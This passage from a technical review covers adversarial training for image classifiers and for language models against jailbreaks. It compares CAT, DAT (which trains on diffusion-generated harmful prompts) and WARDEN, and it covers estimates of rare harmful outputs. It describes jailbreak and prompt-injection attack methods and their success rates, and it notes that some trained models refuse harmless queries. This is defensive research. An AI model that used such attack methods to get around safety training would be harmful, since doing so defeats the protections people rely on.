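The practical algorithm keeps the preference for high losses. To save time, it draws one adversarial image for each original and compares the weights across different originals. With the theoretical weights, the easiest images in a batch would dominate training, so Zhang and colleagues replace c₂ = 0.42 in the weights with β = 0.001. An image with a loss of 5 then gets a weight only 0.5% lower than an image with a loss of 0. According to their analysis, this version minimises an entropic loss between the mean and the maximum, with t = c₂ − β = 0.419, and gives slightly less weight to images with many high-loss perturbations.

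That analysis also assumes that the algorithm samples exactly from the adversarial distribution. The sampler, Langevin dynamics, follows the gradient towards likely images and adds random noise at each step. The experiments used a step size of 0.3, for which the standard algorithm adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.77, but they used 0.001. With so little noise, the procedure is close to plain gradient ascent on c₂f − c₁‖δ‖². This is the penalised attack that Sinha and colleagues used, with a penalty weight of c₁/c₂ ≈ 0.71.

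Exact sampling would not have helped under these settings. At c₁ = 0.3, the least likely brightness of a pixel is at least 74% as probable under p as the most likely one. Images drawn from p would therefore be almost pure noise, and a bound on errors on such images has little practical meaning.

The experiments are best read as a test of a penalised adversarial attack. Zhang and colleagues compared the method with several kinds of adversarial training. The table shows a selection of the results, including probabilistic robustness under perturbations of scale 0.2. WRN-50-2 is a larger network than ResNet-18, and MART is the variant of adversarial training mentioned earlier.

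| Network and data | Training method | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD | Probabilistic robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 77.03% |
| | AT-PR | 80.33% | 40.58% | 78.22% |
| | Probabilistic adversarial training | 82.44% | 32.53% | 80.62% |
| WRN-50-2, CIFAR-100 | PGD | 49.55% | 24.04% | 58.99% |
| | MART | 42.61% | 24.67% | 66.51% |
| | AT-PR | 48.47% | 22.02% | 61.58% |
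| | Probabilistic adversarial training | 49.95% | 17.26% | 67.12% |

The new method had the highest probabilistic robustness for both networks on both data sets, with a larger lead at larger perturbation scales. Its accuracy under PGD attack was 5 to 15 points lower than that of PGD training, but still far above the near-zero results of noise training in PRBench. This is consistent with an algorithm that trains on adversarial images and hardly reweights them. Each attack takes 100 steps, compared with 10 for the baselines.

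Zhang and colleagues credit much of the gain to the weights. Removing them lowered probabilistic robustness from 67.12% to 63.98% for the larger network on CIFAR-100, but raised it slightly, from 59.78% to 59.83%, for ResNet-18. The weights differ by only half a percent, so they are unlikely to have caused a three-point change. The results have no error bars, and variation between training runs could explain the change. In another test, adding the weights to one-step training raised accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 42.63% for WRN-50-2 on CIFAR-10, but left it near zero in the other three cases. This looks less like an effect of the weights than catastrophic overfitting that, by chance, did not occur in one run.

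The experiments also lack the most informative baseline, a network trained on Gaussian noise. This training directly minimises the expected loss in the bound and needs only one random draw per image.

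## Average and worst-case errors in adversarial training of language models

For images, a norm ball defines the allowed perturbations. For text, it is much less clear which changes to an input should count.

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Replacing one token can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite can preserve it, so there is no obvious distance between prompts for ε to bound. The set of possible prompts is also too large to check, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens.

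The goal usually differs as well. Adversarial training of an image classifier aims to keep its answer the same when the input changes slightly, whereas safety training aims to make a language model avoid harmful responses to any prompt, including those designed to get around its training (jailbreaks).

### Perturbing vectors instead of words

The first layer of a language model replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding. The choice of token is discrete, so it has no gradient, but everything after the first layer is differentiable, and backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every embedding. An attack can therefore add a perturbation δ to the embeddings and improve it step by step, as PGD does with pixels. Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as continuous adversarial training (CAT). It takes orders of magnitude less compute than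 searching over actual tokens during training.

For images, the loss that an attack finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the perturbed image is itself a possible input. This does not hold when the attack perturbs a language model's embeddings. The attack's loss is at most the maximum over the perturbed embeddings available to it, but the defender cares about the maximum over all the real prompts that someone might type. The attack's loss can be higher than the maximum over real prompts, because most of the perturbed embeddings correspond to no text. It can also be lower, because some real prompts, such as longer ones, have embeddings outside the set available to the attack.

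Suppose a prompt has one token, with its embedding at 0 on a line, and the attack can move it by at most 1.5. The loss is 0.1 at the start and peaks at 2 at the point 0.5, where there is no token. The only other token within reach is at 1, with a loss of 0.3, so the attack overestimates the danger. If a token at 3, which is out of reach, has a loss of 5, the attack underestimates the danger instead. Enlarging B until it contains T would make the exact maximum an upper bound, but a gradient search does not find the exact maximum. The bound might also be useless, since an attacker who can choose any vectors may be able to produce almost any response.

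Whether embedding attacks prepare a model for real prompts is therefore an empirical question. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why they should, but only for linear self-attention, a much simplified form of the networks in use. Some evidence favours ordinary text attacks for defending against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model is only supposed to process. *SecPO* (2026) reports that the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 1.8% after training on ordinary text attacks, and between 2.2% and 7.0% after six versions of training with embedding attacks.

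### Separating two sources of error

Models trained with embedding attacks can resist heavily optimised prompts and still fail when someone rewords or translates a request. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) attributes this to poor coverage. A fixed training set represents few of the prompts that people might use, and a better search around each training prompt does not help with the others. In the earlier breakdown of the robust loss, poor coverage increases R − R̂, the gap between the loss on new data and on training data, while a weak search increases R̂ − R̂_attack.

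Hu and colleagues' method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates more prompts using a diffusion language model. Most language models learn only the probability of a response given a prompt. A diffusion language model learns the joint distribution of prompts and responses, so it can also sample prompts that plausibly precede a given response. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts with the diffusion model LLaDA-8B and kept the 16 that most effectively elicited harmful responses from the model they wanted to protect.

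Training then minimises

E over y and x of [ max over δ of L_adv(x + δ, y) ] + λ E over ordinary prompts of [ KL(p₀‖p_θ) ],

where y is a harmful response, x is a sampled prompt, and

L_adv = log p_θ(y | x + δ) − log p_θ(refusal | x + δ).

L_adv is −2.3 when a refusal is ten times as likely as the harmful response, and rises to +2.3 if a perturbation reverses the ratio. The KL term penalises differences between the model's output probabilities and those of the original model, p₀, on harmless conversations, which discourages the model from refusing everything. The attack's norm limit of 10 million is so large that only the number of gradient steps, 20 for one model and 40 for the other, restricts the attack.

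Hu and colleagues prove that the robust loss on sampled prompts is close to the robust loss on real ones if the diffusion model is accurate. They measure accuracy by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance averages τ and all losses lie between −M and M, the two robust losses differ by at most 2Mτ.

The theorem does not cover the filtered prompts used in the experiments. Keeping 16 prompts out of 1,000 puts all the probability on a region that had 1.6% of it before, so even with a perfect diffusion model τ would be about 0.98. The bound is then almost 2M, the largest possible difference. In effect, the filter selects the worst 1.6% of the sampled prompts. This resembles CVaR with ρ = 0.016, except that the prompts are selected once, before training, and stay the same as the model improves.

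### How much better coverage helped

Hu and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. An attack succeeds on a request if an automatic judge rates at least one of the resulting responses as harmful. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, where lower is better. The "any attack" column also includes a fifth category, in which the model receives the unaltered request 1,000 times. XSTest measures how often a model complies with harmless requests that sound dangerous.

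| Training | Optimised (GCG) | Written by another model (PAIR) | Random variations (BoN) | Diffusion-generated | Any attack | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

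MixAT combines embedding attacks with attacks on actual tokens. For Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, 18% of requests had at least one successful attack after DAT, compared with 75% after MixAT and 93% after CAT. DAT used twice as many attack steps as CAT on this model, so better coverage may not explain the whole difference between them.

Most of DAT's advantage is against diffusion-generated prompts, which come from the same method as its training prompts. On Llama-3-8B, the share of requests on which at least one attack from the other four categories succeeds must lie between the highest individual success rate and the sum of the four rates. This range is 8 to 18% for DAT, 13 to 17% for CAT and 4 to 10% for MixAT, so DAT has no clear advantage there. The evaluation also has no category for translated requests, one of the failures that motivated DAT. However, diffusion-generated prompts made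 for one model succeeded against five others more often than optimised prompts did, so they seem to expose a weakness that many models share.

Training on the diffusion prompts without embedding attacks protected well against similar prompts but barely at all against random variations. This is good evidence that a wider set of prompts cannot replace the local search. Increasing the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 also reduced the success rate of diffusion-generated attacks from 54% to 22%.

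Hu and colleagues then replaced the 16 most effective prompts with the 16 least effective. At equal compliance with harmless requests, the model resisted 39% of diffusion-generated attacks, down from 78%. They take this to show that training prompts must come from the part of natural language most likely to lead to harmful responses. But the filter ranks prompts by how badly the original model handles them, which may not match how natural they are, so the comparison supports training on hard prompts at least as much as covering the distribution faithfully.

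### Reweighting the examples in a batch

A training set can also contain the important prompts but give them too little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the embedding attack and change how training averages the resulting losses. Their method, WARDEN, solves

min over θ of max over Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ r of { E_Q[L] − κ KL(Q‖P) },

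where P gives equal probability to every training example, L is the loss after the embedding attack, and κ is a small positive constant. As with any f-divergence, Q can only reweight prompts that are already in the training set.

The maximum over Q has the dual form

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + (λ + κ) log E_P[ exp(L/(λ + κ)) ] }.

To see why, suppose we subtract an extra penalty of λ per unit of divergence from the adversary's objective and add the constant λr. For any Q within the budget r, the constant is at least as large as the extra penalty, so this change cannot lower the adversary's maximum. The penalty per unit of divergence is now λ + κ, and the budget is no longer needed as a separate constraint. The maximum is then the entropic loss from the discussion of distributionally robust optimisation, with t = 1/(λ + κ), plus λr. Every λ therefore gives an upper bound, and convex duality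 shows that the lowest bound is exact.

In a training step, example i receives the weight

wᵢ = exp(Lᵢ/(λ + κ)) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ/(λ + κ)).

Suppose a batch of four examples has losses 1, 1, 1 and 3, and κ = 0.1. The settings below are within the range Zhang and colleagues used.

| Setting | λ | Weight of the hard example | Weight of each other example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform average | – | 25% | 25% |
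| Fixed λ | 5 | 33% | 22% |
| Optimal λ for r = 0.1 | 2.1 | 46% | 18% |
| Optimal λ for r = 0.8 | 0.6 | 85% | 5% |

Zhang and colleagues include κ for numerical stability, but it also keeps trivial differences in loss from changing the weights much. With losses of 1, 1, 1 and 1.02, the last example gets 29% of the weight at r = 0.1. Without κ it would get 46%, as before.

WARDEN computes the weights separately for each batch, whereas the formula defines them over the whole training set. A hard example therefore gains weight only relative to the other examples in its batch. If every loss in one batch is 3 and every loss in the next is 1, all the weights stay equal, although reweighting the whole training set would favour the first batch.

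### Results of WARDEN

One version of WARDEN updates λ gradually as the model trains, while the other uses a numerical solver to find the optimal λ for every batch. Zhang and colleagues added each version to CAT and to CAPO, a related method that trains the model to prefer safe responses under embedding attacks. They tested the models on 40 requests from the HarmBench collection, using four kinds of attack: direct requests, human-written jailbreaks and two automated methods. The table gives average attack success rates, with the score on harmless queries in brackets. The researchers trained the baselines themselves.

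| Model and base method | Uniform average | WARDEN, learned λ | WARDEN, optimal λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5% (90) | 3.9% (100) | 6.3% (97.5) |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% (97.5) | 19.8% (55) | 12.1% (47.5) |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0% (100) | 5.6% (95) | 5.8% (95) |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% (97.5) | 38.6% (95) | 20.6% (95) |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6% (97.5) | 7.8% (97.5) | 6.5% (97.5) |
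| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3% (100) | 0.0% (65) | 4.5% (100) |

Mistral-7B with CAPO shows the clearest improvement, as the attack success rate fell by more than half with almost no loss of helpfulness. On Zephyr-7B, CAPO with WARDEN answered only about half the harmless queries well, so at least part of its apparent robustness may come from refusing too much. The same caveat applies to the perfect result on Llama-3-8B.

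Many of the smaller gains could be variation between training runs. A CAT version of Llama-3-8B that others had released scored 1.3%, whereas the version Zhang and colleagues trained scored 6.3%, a difference larger than several of the improvements in the table. With λ fixed at 5, Mistral-7B with CAPO had a success rate of 53.6%, worse than with the uniform average, although a large λ should bring the two methods closer together.

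Stronger reweighting did not always help. On Mistral-7B, the attack success rate fell as r increased to about 0.1, then rose again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a large r concentrates training on too few examples. They also acknowledge that reweighting known attacks does not guarantee protection against very different ones.

### Where to take the maximum

The methods differ in where they replace an average with a maximum. CAT takes the worst perturbation of each prompt and then averages over prompts. Tilted risk minimisation, applied to unaltered prompts, would instead take the worst weighting of the examples without perturbing any of them. WARDEN does both:

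max over Q of E_Q[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Reweighting examples by their loss under attack can emphasise different examples from reweighting by their original loss. Suppose prompt A has a loss of 0.1 as written and 2.0 under its worst perturbation, while prompt B has losses of 1.0 and 1.2. Using the original losses shifts training towards B, but using the losses under attack shifts it towards A.

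DAT also uses the worst perturbation, but averages over a larger set of prompts that its filter has made harder. WARDEN could not have found those prompts, but its weights could be applied to them. Neither paper tests this combination.

### Estimating rare failures

One can estimate how often a model fails instead of searching for the worst prompt. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the task as finding the probability that a prompt from a stated distribution produces a certain kind of output, when that probability is too small for ordinary sampling to estimate. Wu and Hilton studied single output tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in transformers with one, two or four layers. Each method could run the model 65,536 times.

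Importance sampling estimates the probability of an output by drawing prompts from a distribution q that makes the output more common, then weighting each prompt x by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. Training the model to lower this estimate means finding prompts that cause the failure and training on them, which Wu and Hilton identify as essentially adversarial training. It still differs from optimising for the worst case, because the weights make a failure count in proportion to its probability under p, which a worst-case search ignores.

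Their other approach, which needs no failing prompt, records the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, splits each record into two parts, and recombines the parts as if they were independent. This gives n² artificial records from n prompts, or about 4 billion from 65,536. Importance sampling was more accurate in their experiments, but it can only work if the search finds failures. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input with a particular output is infeasible, but estimating that output's probability is easy if one treats the hash as random.

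Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that searches over prompts often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Recombining activations tended to give overestimates, because the parts are not really independent. Their alternative method approaches the failure in stages and multiplies the conditional probabilities of each stage, so nine stages of 10% each would give 10⁻⁹. It was more accurate than recombination on two of the three small models and about equal on the third when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, recombination's upward bias became an advantage.

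Much of the research on larger models concerns randomness in their responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several models without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. They used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful response to each request, which took 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling.

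These figures depend heavily on the automatic judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one response flagged as harmful in 10,000 draws, even if the model were perfectly safe. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can shift the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, in one case from about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, so an estimate for a single wording is weak evidence about the underlying request.

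In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict risk across many requests by extrapolating from the most dangerous requests in a small test. Let Q(n) be the probability of a harmful response that only one request in n exceeds. They assume that −ln Q(n) follows a power law in n. If −ln Q(n) is 8 at n = 100 and 4 at n = 1,000, it should be 1 at n = 100,000. The probability of harm then rises from 0.03% to 1.8% to 37%, so a test with 1,000 requests could look reassuring even though a much larger deployment would be unsafe.

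Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability of a specific harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some were so far off that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

Many small risks add up. If each of 10,000 requests independently has a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one is about 63%, although no single request looks dangerous. A search for the worst prompt would miss this cumulative risk. It can also find failures too rare to occur in practice, or overlook common ones because it searches the wrong kind of prompt. Forecasting risk from test requests assumes that future requests come from the same distribution, which is false when an attacker adapts to the model.
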